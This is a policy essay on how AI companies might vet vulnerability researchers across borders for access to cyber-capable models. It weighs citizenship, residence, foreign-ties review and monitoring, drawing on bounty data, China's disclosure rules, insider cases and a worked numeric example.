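| Best guess | 15–20% | About a quarter | Between a third and a half |

The Five Eyes range for 2019 starts with the American and Canadian shares, which total 23%. Britain, Australia and New Zealand each ranked below Canada's 4%, so together they added at most about 12 points. The NATO range is wide because HackerOne's top six countries account for only 53% of the money. The 2021 NATO figure adds the American and EU shares. It wrongly includes a few EU countries outside the alliance, such as Austria and Ireland, but leaves out Britain, Canada and Turkey, which probably earned more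 than those few did.

If these shares still hold, a company that admitted only people living in the Five Eyes countries would exclude the researchers who earn about three-quarters of bounty money. Judging by Bugcrowd's list, the excluded share of researchers would be even larger.

### What the counts leave out

Nobody has a full list of vulnerability researchers to sample from, so survey results depend heavily on who answers. *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty* (2023) states that the exact demographics are unknown. It surveyed two groups. In the group of 56 people, 38% lived in North America and 25% in South Asia. In the group of 159, 14% lived in North America and 40% in South Asia.

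Outside researchers who study the platforms have to rely on what users write in their profiles. *Making Markets for Information Security* (2022) collected 124,172 publicly listed HackerOne reports and worked out a country for 3,354 security researchers. The country ranking closely matched HackerOne's own survey, which had India, the United States and Russia at the top. The security researchers were spread around the world more like remote gig workers than like software developers, which makes sense because a $500 bounty is worth much more in Dhaka than in Boston.

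All these figures record where people live or where the money goes, not citizenship. An Indian citizen in Seattle counts as American, although a citizens-only rule would exclude her. Bounty data also miss employees who look for flaws in their own company's products, volunteers who report flaws without pay, and people who sell to brokers or governments. Iranians living in Iran barely appear, because American platforms generally can't pay them.

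The number of researchers in a country is also a poor guide to how much they find. China isn't in Bugcrowd's top ten, but Benincasa (2024) calculates in *From World Champions to State Assets* that Chinese researchers supplied 27% of all vulnerabilities reported to Apple, Microsoft and Google's Android between 2017 and 2023. A handful of people supplied much of this. Between 2021 and 2023, Yuki Chen's company, Cyber Kunlun, made more than 40% of the Chinese reports to Microsoft, and Chen made more than 60% of the company's, or about a quarter of the Chinese total.

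A rule that excluded Chinese researchers could therefore hurt defenders far out of proportion to the number of people it excluded. But China also has the best-documented system for turning security findings over to the state.

### China's two-day rule

China's vulnerability disclosure rule is dated 12 July 2021 and took effect on 1 September, according to Mok (2021), *Provisions for the Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, lists it as still in force. Companies must report flaws in their network products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning of them. The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules* reports that researchers may not publish details of a flaw until the vendor has had a reasonable chance to fix it.

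Cary and Del Rosso (2023), in *Sleight of hand*, traced what happens to a report after that. The ministry shares it with the police ministry and with CNCERT/CC, which coordinates the national response to cyberattacks. CNCERT/CC runs its own database and passes reports to partner organisations, which are supposed to use them to protect customers. The partners include a regional office of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, and a known military contractor connected to the hacking of an American health insurer.

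PHP's maintainers took 71 days to release their October patch. If a company covered by the Chinese rule had received Calif's report, Chinese officials could have had the details within two days, nearly ten weeks before anyone else could protect themselves.

The Ministry of State Security also has a separate database, which companies supply voluntarily. Cary and Del Rosso counted 151 of these companies, with at least 1,190 vulnerability researchers who together report at least 1,955 flaws a year, including at least 141 critical ones. The companies' rewards include cash, honorary titles and better access to government contracts, according to *China's Zero-Day Pipeline*, an analysis by Recorded Future, an American company that sells threat intelligence. Benincasa notes that the top tier of suppliers includes Cyber Kunlun, which employs one of Microsoft's most valuable outside researchers.

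#### Whom the rule binds

The rule's 48-hour reporting duty falls on organisations doing business in China, according to a correction to Benincasa's article. The article had originally described it as a duty of Chinese researchers, as writers often do. Cary and Del Rosso read the duty as covering flaws both in a company's own products and in those it uses. The rule affects independent researchers indirectly, because they must work with the vendor before publishing, and the vendor must report the flaw.

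So a Brazilian who reports a bug to a manufacturer in Shenzhen sets off the same process as a Chinese researcher would, but a Chinese citizen in Munich doesn't set it off by reporting a bug to a German company with no business in China.

The wording leaves officials plenty of room to decide otherwise. Scott and colleagues point out that it's unclear how the rule applies to multinationals with offices in China, or to a researcher whose employer also makes network products. The best-known penalty followed a disclosure in November 2021, when Chen Zhaojun, an engineer at Alibaba's cloud business, privately told the Apache Software Foundation about Log4Shell, a severe flaw in free software that companies around the world used. This was normal coordinated disclosure, but a month later the ministry suspended Alibaba Cloud from an information-sharing partnership for six months, apparently because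 the company had not told the ministry promptly. It remains uncertain whether officials relied on the new rule or on a clause in Alibaba's contract, but in either case other Chinese companies could conclude that they should report flaws to the ministry promptly.

China's National Intelligence Law, passed in 2017, goes further because it covers people as well as companies. Article 7 requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with the law, and it doesn't limit this duty to citizens living in China. That is the best legal argument for considering citizenship itself. In practice, officials would struggle to enforce the duty against a Chinese engineer in Toronto unless she had family or property in China.

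### What happened to Chinese reports afterwards

Scott and colleagues tested whether the 2021 rule reduced the number of flaws that Chinese researchers reported to foreign vendors, as many people had expected. They used public credits from Apple, Microsoft, VMware, F5 and the open-source company Red Hat, and assigned each credited organisation to a country. They then looked for changes around three dates: July 2020, when the Chinese government published a draft law with a reporting requirement; July 2021, when the rule appeared; and September 2021, when it took effect.

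They found no clear effect at Apple or VMware, and F5 had no identifiable Chinese contributors to begin with. At Red Hat, Chinese reports had fallen in 2017, long before the rule. Only Microsoft's data dropped sharply at one of the dates. Reports credited to Chinese organisations fell from 59 in June 2020 to 11 in July and stayed low. A statistical model based on earlier months and reports from other countries predicted about 27 a month for the following period, but the actual average was about 11.

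Almost all of the drop came from one company, the Beijing security firm Qihoo 360. Microsoft credited it with finding 691 flaws before July 2020 and 11 afterwards. On 5 June 2020, the US Commerce Department put Qihoo 360 on its Entity List, which restricts trade with named foreign organisations. Scott and colleagues think the listing explains the drop better than the Chinese legislation does. If they're right, Microsoft lost its most productive outside source of bug reports because of an American restriction on a Chinese company.

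Benincasa suggests that some of the missing research had only changed employers. Yuki Chen, who had made nearly 70% of his Qihoo team's reports to Microsoft, left in 2020 with several colleagues to start Cyber Kunlun, whose reports then rose steadily. Scott and colleagues also found a rise of about the same size in reports with no known country or no credit at all, perhaps because Microsoft was still clearing Qihoo's old reports and preferred not to name the company. The data can't separate these explanations, and the size of the real loss is unknown.

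The evidence from later years is more worrying, though harder to interpret. In May 2025, Insurance Journal cited experts who said Chinese hacking research had become more secretive since the new laws. Recorded Future reports that organisations connected to the state databases are making fewer disclosures to vendors and the public, even as more organisations join. The Tianfu Cup did not take place publicly in 2024, and the organisers of another contest released almost no details of what its contestants had found.

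Recorded Future concludes that China is probably stockpiling flaws. Its count of zero-days used by Chinese state groups fell from twelve in 2023 to five in 2024, then rose to ten, out of 104 identified worldwide, at the time of writing in 2025. Fewer attacks could be a sign of stockpiling, but the groups could also have had fewer flaws to use or become better at hiding. The evidence establishes that the Chinese government can see many flaws early, but how many it keeps for attacks is much less certain.

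### Microsoft's limits on early details

The Microsoft Active Protections Program gives security companies details of flaws before the patches come out, so they can prepare protections for their customers. In 2025 attackers exploited flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint software, and Microsoft investigated whether the attackers had learned of the flaws through a leak from the programme.

In July 2025 Microsoft cut back what some members of its early-warning programme for software flaws receive. The limit applies in "countries where they're required to report vulnerabilities to their governments", according to Bloomberg Tax's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025). Windows Central reports that the programme had about a dozen Chinese companies. They now get only a general written description when the patch is released, instead of demonstration code in advance.

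The limit depends on which country's law governs the company, not on its employees' citizenship. An American at a member company in Beijing no longer gets the early details, while a Chinese citizen at a member company in California still does. Microsoft also doesn't have to prove that any particular company leaked, which would have been difficult. The drawback is that customers of honest Chinese security firms get protection later.

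Taken literally, Microsoft's wording could also cover the EU, whose Cyber Resilience Act makes software makers report certain flaws to public authorities within 24 hours. More than 50 organisations and experts objected to an early draft, Benincasa writes, because dozens of agencies could have seen unfixed flaws. The final law limits the duty to flaws that attackers are already exploiting, which makes the reports much less useful to a spy agency. A company that copies Microsoft's approach would therefore have to check which flaws officials receive and what they can do with them, not just whether a reporting law exists.

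### Williams, the ransomware responders and the North Korean workers

Tools or findings can also end up in the wrong hands without compulsion. In three recent sets of American criminal cases, people with a trusted nationality, or a convincing claim to one, caused the damage without a foreign government having to force them.

Peter Williams, an Australian living in Washington, ran Trenchant, a division of the US defence contractor L3Harris that develops hacking tools for the American government and a few allies. Between 2022 and 2025 he stole at least eight components of these tools and sold them to Operation Zero, a Russian broker that advertised the Russian government as a customer. The broker promised him millions of dollars in cryptocurrency. Williams pleaded guilty to stealing trade secrets in October 2025, and in February 2026 a federal judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison. The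 US Treasury sanctioned Operation Zero at the same time.

The Williams case is strong evidence against treating allied nationality as a sign of reliability. A rule that admitted citizens of the Five Eyes countries would have let him in among the first, because he was an executive who had reportedly worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency. People also cite the case as proof that citizenship is a bad test, but a rule that admitted only Americans would have excluded him. The case has no bearing on whether Australia could compel its citizens, because Williams acted for money.

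The ransomware case is a better argument against an Americans-only rule. Ryan Goldberg managed responses to cyberattacks at the security firm Sygnia, and Kevin Martin worked at DigitalMint, negotiating with ransomware gangs on behalf of victims. In 2023 the two Americans and an accomplice attacked US companies with ransomware from the BlackCat gang. One victim paid them about $1.2 million. Goldberg and Martin pleaded guilty in December 2025 to conspiring to commit extortion, which carries a maximum sentence of 20 years.

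On paper, both men were the kind of defender that vetted cyber access is for. They had professional experience, American citizenship and jobs in the security industry. A check of their work history would have made them look more trustworthy. If they had used a model for the attacks, monitoring their use of it would have been more likely to catch them.

North Korea's remote workers get past identity checks by taking technology jobs at foreign companies under false names, and they send their wages home to the regime. In Arizona, Christina Chapman kept dozens of laptops that employers had sent out for staff they believed were Americans working from home. North Koreans logged in to the laptops from abroad. The scheme used the stolen identities of 68 Americans and involved more than 300 US companies. In July 2025 a judge sentenced Chapman to 102 months in prison. Security companies have been deceived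 in the same way. In 2024 KnowBe4, which trains office workers to recognise scams, hired a North Korean after four video interviews and a clean background check on the American whose identity he had stolen.

Matching a photo ID to a live selfie, as OpenAI and Anthropic do, should stop many people from using borrowed identities, but it wouldn't stop an American who sells the use of his own. Minh Vong, a naturalised citizen in Maryland, got software jobs in his own name and let someone in China do the work, some of it for the Federal Aviation Administration. He proved his citizenship in a job interview by holding up a genuine passport. A judge sentenced him to 15 months in prison in December 2025.

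A citizens-only rule would make men like Vong more valuable to foreign intelligence services, which would then need an American to open the account and could probably find one. The physical security keys that OpenAI requires make this harder, but a willing partner can mail the key or plug it in.

These few cases were chosen because they came to court, so they can't show how often Americans or Australians abuse trust compared with anyone else. They do show that citizenship checks fail in several ways, and that two of the three groups were after ordinary criminal profit. Bugcrowd's survey suggests that money is a common motive in the field, with 74% of respondents giving financial gain as a reason they hack and 6.4% giving patriotism. Most of them presumably earn the money honestly, and 85% said that reporting a critical flaw mattered more than being paid for it.

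### Counts of spies by birthplace

A proper comparison would need the rate at which people of each nationality betray secrets when they have the chance. The closest available figures are counts of spies the United States has caught.

In *Espionage, Espionage-Related Crimes, and Immigration* (2021), Alex Nowrasteh of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that favours immigration, identified 1,485 people who had spied or committed related crimes in the United States between 1990 and 2019. Of these, 890 (60%) were born abroad, 583 were born in America, and he couldn't establish where the other 12 were born. Immigrants never made up more than about 14% of the population in those years, so they were heavily overrepresented among them.

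This is weaker evidence for a nationality test than it first appears, because the count includes offences such as illegally exporting technology and stealing trade secrets for a foreign government's benefit, which people with business contacts abroad have more opportunity to commit. Investigators also find more crime where they look for it. From 2018 to 2022, the Justice Department's China Initiative directed prosecutors towards cases with Chinese connections, and several of its cases against academics collapsed. Nobody can correct the totals for spies whom investigators never suspected.

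Birthplace would also be a very poor screening tool even if the count were perfect. The 890 foreign-born offenders amount to about 30 a year, in an immigrant population that had reached nearly 45 million by 2019. A company that excluded everyone born abroad would turn away a very large number of innocent people for each spy it stopped, and it would still admit the 39% of offenders who were native-born.

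Katherine Herbig's 2017 study for the Defense Department, *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015*, examined 209 Americans. Those who began spying after 1990 were more likely than earlier spies to be naturalised citizens and to have relatives or other ties abroad. Many of the 209 had held clearances, so they had met a citizenship requirement and passed a background investigation.

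The two studies can't be combined to estimate the separate risks posed by citizens and non-citizens. The government keeps most non-citizens away from classified information, so nearly everyone able to betray it is a citizen, and a high proportion of citizens among such spies isn't evidence that foreigners are safer. Herbig's findings support looking at foreign ties, as American clearance officials already do, more than they support looking at citizenship, since the people with those ties could all have been American citizens by then.

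### Open-weight models as a substitute

Researchers whom AI companies exclude could still download an open-weight model and run it themselves. The best open-weight models are Chinese, and Chinese models are an estimated three to seven months behind American ones. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt write that Anthropic's Mythos costs roughly 25 times as much to run as smaller models. An excluded freelancer might therefore have chosen a cheaper model for much of her work anyway.

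The gap between open and closed models varies by task. RUSI found in June 2026 that some open models were approaching the best closed ones in cyber tests, but closed models kept an advantage in the hardest reasoning about how to exploit a flaw. It also stressed that results depend heavily on the operator's skill and the software around the model. In late 2025, a Chinese state group combined an ordinary commercial model with the group's own tools to automate most of an operation against about thirty targets.

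Chinese companies are building such systems too. According to it-daily's *AI vulnerability scanning*, a subsidiary of Qihoo 360 says its team of AI agents has found around 1,000 vulnerabilities and comes close to what Anthropic described for Mythos in April. Outsiders question the comparison. If it is even partly true, barring Chinese researchers from American models would not stop their companies from using AI to find flaws, and the companies would have less reason to report those flaws to American vendors.

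An excluded bounty hunter in Lagos could therefore still find plenty of bugs with an open model, though she would need to buy or rent powerful hardware to run it, or pay a company that hosts it. She would be at the greatest disadvantage when building a working exploit to prove that a bug was dangerous, which is also the work that OpenAI and Anthropic restrict most. Many of her competitors in Europe and America would have better tools for the same bounties, and a vendor normally pays only the first person to report a flaw.

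Attackers can also use open models, so the better those models substitute for restricted ones, the less exclusion hinders either attackers or defenders. A nationality rule can only do more good than harm if it keeps out a higher proportion of attackers than of defenders, and it's hard to see how it would. A state intelligence service has money, hardware and people who can obtain a foreign identity, while a freelancer in Dhaka has none of these and would probably obey the rule.

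#### Do defenders need more people finding flaws?

A supporter of exclusion could reply that finding flaws is no longer the bottleneck. HackerOne reports that the number of valid reports awaiting a fix rose by 131% between 2024 and 2026, even though companies were fixing critical flaws 61% faster. eSecurity Planet describes a surge of AI-assisted reports to Microsoft and warns that simple ones may overwhelm the staff who sort them. Researchers' average earnings from Microsoft fell from about $49,000 to $35,000. If vendors can't keep up with the reports they already get, one more person sending them may add little.

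This is a good point about routine bugs, but it is weaker for the rare flaws that matter most. PHP's maintainers, for example, fixed the memory flaw only after Calif had built an exploit. Researchers can also use these models to check other people's reports and write patches, which would help with the backlog.

Excluded researchers might keep the flaws they find to themselves or publish them before they are patched. In Bugcrowd's survey, 65% said they had at some point not disclosed a flaw because the company offered no clear way to report it. In 2026 a researcher known as Nightmare Eclipse published working exploits for unpatched Microsoft flaws, accusing the company of mishandling reports and withholding payment. Neither example concerns nationality, and most people an AI company rejects will just be annoyed. But coordinated disclosure depends on researchers choosing to cooperate, and a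 rule that treats a whole country as suspect gives researchers there less reason to do so.

### Citizenship

Citizenship has very little to do with whether a researcher will use a tool honestly. Williams, Goldberg and Martin all had passports that most nationality rules would favour, and counts of spies can't give a reliable rate for any country. In a few cases, citizenship helps show which state might pressure someone. China's intelligence law, for instance, explicitly covers citizens. Citizenship is therefore a reason to ask a researcher further questions, mostly about family and travel, but weak grounds for refusing her. A Chinese citizen who settled in Vancouver with her parents may be less exposed to Chinese pressure than a Canadian citizen whose parents stayed in Chengdu.

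### Residence

Where a researcher lives is better evidence of risk than nationality, because it determines which police can detain her. Most of the distinctive features of China's system also work through companies operating there. But residence doesn't distinguish Yuki Chen, whose work has protected a great many Microsoft users, from people who find flaws only for the Ministry of State Security, and Chen's own employer supplies that ministry. If a company applied the test widely, it would exclude most researchers, since most live outside the Five Eyes, and there is no comparable evidence about most of their governments. The evidence about China does not justify excluding people in Bangladesh, Kenya or Brazil.

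### Exposure to compelled access

The most defensible concern is whether a state can force a particular researcher or employer to hand over findings, tools or accounts. Microsoft acted on this concern when it limited early details based on reporting laws, as did Anthropic in October when it told organisations that it considered the risk of compulsion. Outsiders can check much of this risk for a company, including where it operates, who owns it, which laws apply to it and whether it supplies a state database. The important facts about an individual are mostly private, and a person under threat may be too frightened to disclose them.

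Exposure also matters more for some kinds of work. A researcher in Shanghai who uses a model to check that a published patch works produces almost nothing that officials could take. But if she uses it to build an exploit for an unpatched flaw, two days' notice may be enough for officials to make use of it, whatever she intended.

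## Four ways to vet researchers across borders, compared

An AI company could admit only American citizens, or also admit citizens of listed allies. It could instead review each applicant's foreign ties, or ask for proof of security work and then monitor how people use the model. A version of each design already exists in American regulations or company programmes.

Four applicants show how much the designs differ. The first is an American citizen who works as a penetration tester in Ohio and is hiding $80,000 in gambling debts. The second is a Brazilian in Recife who lives on bug bounties and has been credited with finding a dozen flaws. The third is a Chinese citizen and permanent resident of Singapore who teaches software security at a university there and visits her parents in Nanjing every year. The fourth is a stateless Kurdish researcher in Leipzig who has a German residence permit,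 credit for finding five flaws, and parents in Syria.

### Citizens only

No one appears to have published a detailed proposal to reserve vetted cyber access for Americans, but the idea has had support in government. Just Security cites a report in The Information that officials considered barring labs' foreign employees from frontier models. Industry pushback kept this out of the June executive order.

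The argument returned in October, after the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of planting a recording device at the company's headquarters. He has pleaded not guilty. He is a Saudi citizen with a green card who had lived in the United States for more than a decade, according to Dwoskin, Duncan and colleagues (2026), in *An FBI arrest revives fears that U.S. tech companies are hiring spies*. Export screening would have treated him as an American, but a citizens-only rule would have excluded him.

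The best argument for a citizenship requirement is that it works without an investigation. The company checks one document and doesn't have to find out who might threaten a researcher's family in Nanjing or whether a reference from Recife is genuine. The requirement also keeps out foreign misusers whom a more careful review might miss, which matters most if a single misuser could do enormous damage.

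The rule would admit the tester in Ohio and refuse the other three. Checking his passport would not uncover his debts, and someone who learned of them could offer him money for an exploit. Researchers quoted in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem*, by DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026), concluded from the October arrest that AI companies need tighter controls on what employees can access. Those controls would apply to citizens too.

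Katrina Mulligan, who has a senior national security role at OpenAI, argued in April that foreigners working in the industry should be able to become citizens faster. That could help a foreign engineer in San Francisco, but not a researcher who wants to stay in Recife.

If the government imposed such a rule, it would also need a legal basis. In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), U.S. senators ask the administration which public standards it would use to restrict access by foreign nationals, and whether it would rely on export law to restrict people inside the United States.

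### Citizens of listed allies

The arms regulations, ITAR, already have a list of this kind. Section 126.18 (eCFR, *Exemptions regarding intra-company, intra-organization, and intra-governmental transfers*) applies to foreign organisations authorised to hold unclassified American military technology. These organisations may share it with regular employees who are "nationals exclusively" of NATO or EU countries, Australia, Japan, New Zealand or Switzerland. The employees must be in one of those countries or the United States, and normally sign a non-disclosure agreement.

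The word "exclusively" rules out many people with an allied passport. A French engineer who is also a Lebanese citizen doesn't qualify, and neither does the Iranian-born Swede if Iran still counts her as its national.

The Commerce Department's dual-use rules contain a similar exemption with a different list of countries, described in BIS's *Activities that are not deemed reexports*. The United Arab Emirates joined that list in July 2026 but isn't on the ITAR list. The ITAR list also omits South Korea, an American treaty ally, but includes Switzerland, which is neutral.

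Among AI companies, OpenAI has come closest to this design. It gives organisations with few security resources, such as local governments and community banks, access to Daybreak, and its *Daybreak for frontline defenders* announces a plan to extend this to "partner countries". OpenAI would be choosing countries for a support programme, which is different from testing every applicant's nationality.

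Supporters can point out that allied governments already vet their own citizens and confirm the results to each other. Their police and courts also cooperate with American ones. A list would keep a British hospital from being treated as it was in June. A company could also apply it almost as quickly as a citizens-only rule.

A country list copied from ITAR would change nothing for the four applicants. The American would still get in, and the other three would still be excluded. Brazil, China and Singapore aren't on the list, and the Kurdish researcher lives in a listed country but isn't a national of any country. A list based on residence would admit her with no obvious loss of security, but it would still exclude the Brazilian. Judging by bounty payments, a list limited to NATO countries would still exclude researchers who earn at least half the money.

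### Individual review of foreign ties

Section 126.18 also contains a test of the individual. A foreign organisation can use it where its own country's law prevents it from applying the list of allies. The organisation must have procedures against diversion, and it can meet this condition in either of two ways. One is to require a security clearance from the host government. The other is to have employees sign a non-disclosure agreement and screen them for "substantive contacts" with countries under American arms restrictions. These contacts include:

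- regular travel to such a country;
- recent or continuing contact with its agents, brokers or nationals;
- continued allegiance to it;
- a home there, income from there or business relationships with people there;
- other conduct that suggests a risk of diversion.

Under the section, nationality "does not, in and of itself, prohibit access". But if an employee has substantive contacts with people from the most restricted countries, which include China, the organisation must presume a risk of diversion unless the State Department decides otherwise. The organisation must also keep its screening records for five years and show them to American officials on request.

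The State Department adopted this contacts test in 2011, after foreign employers complained that sorting staff by nationality was burdensome and conflicted with human rights laws. One commenter wanted to keep the old standard and cited the recent prosecutions of Chi Mak, Greg Chung and Noshir Gowadia. The department replied that all three would have failed the contacts test, whereas the nationality rules for foreign employees would never have affected them because they were naturalised Americans.

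The reply shows why a review can catch people whom a citizenship rule misses. But it benefits from hindsight, because investigators had by then uncovered the men's contacts, which an employer with a questionnaire might have missed.

The department also said that having a relative in a restricted country doesn't automatically disqualify anyone, but that contact with that country's officials gets closer scrutiny, even if the official is a relative. Employees must disclose their travel fully, and the employer then assesses the risk case by case.

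This guidance matters a great deal to the academic in Singapore, who is in contact with a Chinese national whenever she calls her mother. An employer that read the section literally would presume she was a risk, and would treat most Chinese citizens as the old nationality rule did. An employer that followed the department's guidance would ask what her parents do, whom she meets in China and whether anyone has asked about her work.

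#### Technology control plans

Screening is usually part of a technology control plan, the written rules on who may access controlled technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) looks for six elements in a plan: management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation. When BIS licenses a release of technology to a foreign employee, it may attach further conditions. The standard terms in its *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons* (2024) require the employer to report once a year whether the person's job or immigration status has changed, and the person to certify in writing that they understand the limits.

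Just Security proposes that AI labs adapt these plans for their foreign staff. Labs would log employees' prompts and the model's outputs, not just who opens which file. They would also vet people more thoroughly if their access would allow more harm.

| Employee's access | Proposed check |
|---|---|
| Ordinary work | Immigration status and government lists of restricted people |
| Unreleased models, or tests of cyber and weapons-related abilities | A review of substantive contacts |
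| Power to move model weights or switch off safeguards | The most rigorous review, which can include foreign influence, finances, a detailed questionnaire and continuing checks |

The argument is partly about talent. Just Security cites an estimate that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad. A company that treated all of them as suspects would lose some of them to competitors, including Chinese ones.

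Under the proposal, some jobs would still need an export licence, and labs might have to keep Chinese citizens, who can't normally get ITAR licences, off tests designed to produce weapons-related answers. Just Security argues that this is much better than barring them from the models altogether.

Other proposals take the idea further. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out five levels of access for labs that need protection from the most capable states. Checks range from basic screening to interviews with employees and their referees, and monitoring intensifies at each level. Critical operations require two authorised people. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) likewise recommends clearance-like systems within labs but outside the government's classified programmes.

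All of these proposals concern employees, but an AI company could grade its vetting of outside researchers in the same way. Someone testing a published patch might need only an identity check. Someone building exploits for unpatched flaws would have to answer questions about foreign contacts, and a team attacking power-grid software would get the full review.

The tester in Ohio would pass a review limited to foreign contacts. Only a review that also covered his finances could catch him, and a credit report might not show money he had borrowed from friends. The Brazilian would probably pass if somebody were willing to check him. The academic might get access for verifying patches but not for building exploits. The Kurdish researcher would have to explain her contact with Syria. Her ten years of German records would help with everything except the danger to her parents.

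### Proof of security work and monitoring

OpenAI and Anthropic mostly use this design at the tiers open to individuals. In a statement quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*, OpenAI accepts that models with fewer safeguards carry extra risk, "whether from misuse or misalignment", but considers wide access for defenders crucial.

Monitoring can catch a change in behaviour that no background check would have predicted. If the tester in Ohio starts attacking a company that hasn't hired him, his requests may reveal it. But the logs may look normal if he builds an exploit during an authorised test and sells it afterwards, or if officials force a researcher to hand over a finding.

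The design also depends on people reviewing activity flagged by Anthropic's automated systems. In October, Anthropic normally required that this review be possible. Amazon's Bedrock cloud service didn't support it, so only customers exempt from data retention could use the programme there. The exemption protects their confidential work but weakens the check on which the design relies most.

All four applicants could be eligible for the lower tiers. The academic's nationality wouldn't count against her under the published criteria, and her university could apply for a higher tier as an organisation. The Brazilian would do well on past work but, as an individual, couldn't get the tools for advanced exploitation. The Kurdish researcher's eligibility would depend on whether her documents passed the identity check.

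#### Choosing people by whom they defend

Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, argue for differential access but don't propose a citizenship test. They want access to go first where it would protect the most important systems, such as federal networks and critical infrastructure.

The memo argues that the companies' programmes concentrate too much on finding flaws. A water utility may have no one who can build the model into its daily work, and finding flaws faster hurts it if it can't patch them. The memo therefore calls for a federal task force to identify where models would help most. Federal officials would then negotiate agreements covering both the best models and cheaper ones, and the government would develop standards for automated defence.

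This is a good way to decide who gets help first, but it gives less guidance on whom to refuse. It doesn't exclude the Brazilian, who may find flaws in software that American hospitals use. But a strategy written around American agencies and infrastructure could easily overlook him, since he doesn't work for any of those organisations. The memo also warns that selected organisations become targets themselves, so even those with an important defensive role still need checks on their people and accounts.

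### Combining the designs

Existing rules mix these approaches. ITAR relies on a list of allies where possible and on screening people's contacts where local law is an obstacle. Anthropic's October rules combined proof of work and monitoring with a judgment about each organisation's legal environment. Just Security would keep existing export exceptions for partner countries and use individual review for much of the rest.

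A mixed approach can use each check where it works best. Reviewers could admit researchers to the lower tiers based on their past work alone, and examine foreign ties only for people who build exploits for unpatched flaws.

But a mixture can hide a nationality rule. If a company counts an applicant's country as one factor among many and publishes no criteria, outsiders can't tell whether country decides every case. RUSI wants shared, published standards and some recourse for people placed in the wrong tier. It also recommends principles from information security, including giving people only the access they need and limiting how long it lasts. RUSI concedes that standards take time, and suggests that companies and governments agree on minimum disclosure rules first. A common standard would also make it harder for a government to pressure one company into stricter terms.

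### Who could check someone abroad?

#### The US government

In June 2026, a week before the order on Anthropic's models, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department and intelligence officials 120 days to form partnerships with willing companies. The partnerships are meant to help protect the most advanced AI technologies and "may include" assistance with personnel vetting.

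The promise is weak because agencies can satisfy the memorandum without vetting anybody, and it gives companies and applicants no enforceable rights. The memorandum refers to "personnel," which suggests employees, and does not mention customers or independent researchers. The deadline passed in early October, and there appears to be no public account of what vetting help agencies have given.

This help would be particularly useful in California, according to Just Security. Under state law, an employer that hires an outside firm to investigate someone must tell them what the investigation covers, get their written permission and let them request a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that this can prevent checks for foreign influence, because companies shouldn't show a counterintelligence assessment to its subject.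 Under the proposal, the government could keep the sensitive details and send the lab only a recommendation. Congress could also override the state's procedures for a few sensitive jobs.

That would protect intelligence sources, but it would make mistakes harder to correct. If an agency confused the academic with someone of the same name, the company might refuse her without knowing the reason. A fair version of the proposal would need at least an independent official who could see the file and hear her side.

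#### Home governments

Brazilian police could confirm whether the bounty hunter had a criminal record. Chinese police could do the same for the academic, but asking them might reveal that she was about to get a restricted American hacking tool, and so expose her to the very pressure the review was meant to detect. The Kurdish researcher has no home government, so Germany would have to supply her records.

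#### Employers

Under ITAR, employers do much of the screening abroad. In 2011 the State Department explained that organisations have their own reasons to screen full-time staff carefully, and bear more legal responsibility for them than for contractors. Nine commenters wanted the exemption to include contract workers, but the department agreed only for those who work full time for one organisation, at its premises and under its direction.

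This would leave out the Brazilian, who has no employer. The department also declined to extend the exemption to academic institutions, so the academic's university couldn't have used it. Both would need someone else to vouch for them, whatever their nationality.

#### AI companies

The companies are acquiring some of the necessary skills by recruiting from American intelligence agencies, according to Constantin (2026) in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*. Former officers know what foreign recruitment looks like, but they can't take the agencies' files with them. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting can ever be good enough against the most capable states.

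A company could still check a lot about a researcher abroad. If she lived in Nanjing, it could interview her by video, confirm her job with her university and ask vendors how she had handled past vulnerability reports, but it could not safely question her neighbours. Where a company can't check a researcher's foreign ties well, it would do better to limit what the model will do for her than to treat the lack of information as proof that she is safe or dangerous.

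### An invented example with 10,000 applicants

The numbers in this example are invented, because nobody knows the real rates. Suppose 10,000 people apply, of whom 3,000 are American citizens and 7,000 are foreigners. Suppose also that 0.1% of the citizens and 0.3% of the foreigners would misuse access if they got it. That makes 24 misusers, 3 American and 21 foreign.

A citizens-only rule stops 21 of the 24 misusers and refuses 6,979 honest people. Suppose the company instead reviews everyone, catching half of the misusers and wrongly refusing 5% of honest applicants. The review would stop 12 misusers and refuse about 499 honest people.

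Excluding foreigners therefore stops nine more misusers than the review, but it also turns away about 6,480 more honest people, or 720 for each extra misuser. Overall, it turns away 332 honest people for every misuser it stops, compared with about 42 for the review, even though foreigners in the example are three times as likely as citizens to misuse access.

A list of allied countries falls between the two. If 2,000 of the foreigners came from listed countries and were as honest as the rest, the list would exclude 15 misusers and 4,985 honest people.

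#### When one misuser can do great harm

Stopping nine misusers may be worth almost any loss to defenders if each misuser could shut down a power grid. Let H be the average harm from one misuser, and V the average value that defenders lose when the company refuses one honest researcher. Exclusion does more good than the review when 9H is greater than 6,480V, or when H is more than 720 times V.

V might be about $35,000, roughly what Microsoft's bounty programme paid its average researcher in the latest year. Exclusion would then be worthwhile only if the average misuser did more than $25 million of damage. The ransomware attack by the two American security professionals brought in about $1.2 million, but a working exploit for software that runs most websites could do far more harm.

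The threshold also depends on how well each method works in practice.

| Assumption | Misusers stopped by exclusion | Misusers stopped by review | Exclusion is better if H is more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 21 | 12 | 720 times V |
| A third of foreign misusers get in through an American's account | 14 | 12 | 3,240 times V |
| The review catches only a tenth of foreign misusers | 21 | 3.6 | 372 times V |
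| Monitoring also stops half of the misusers who get in, before they do harm | 22.5 | 18 | 1,440 times V |

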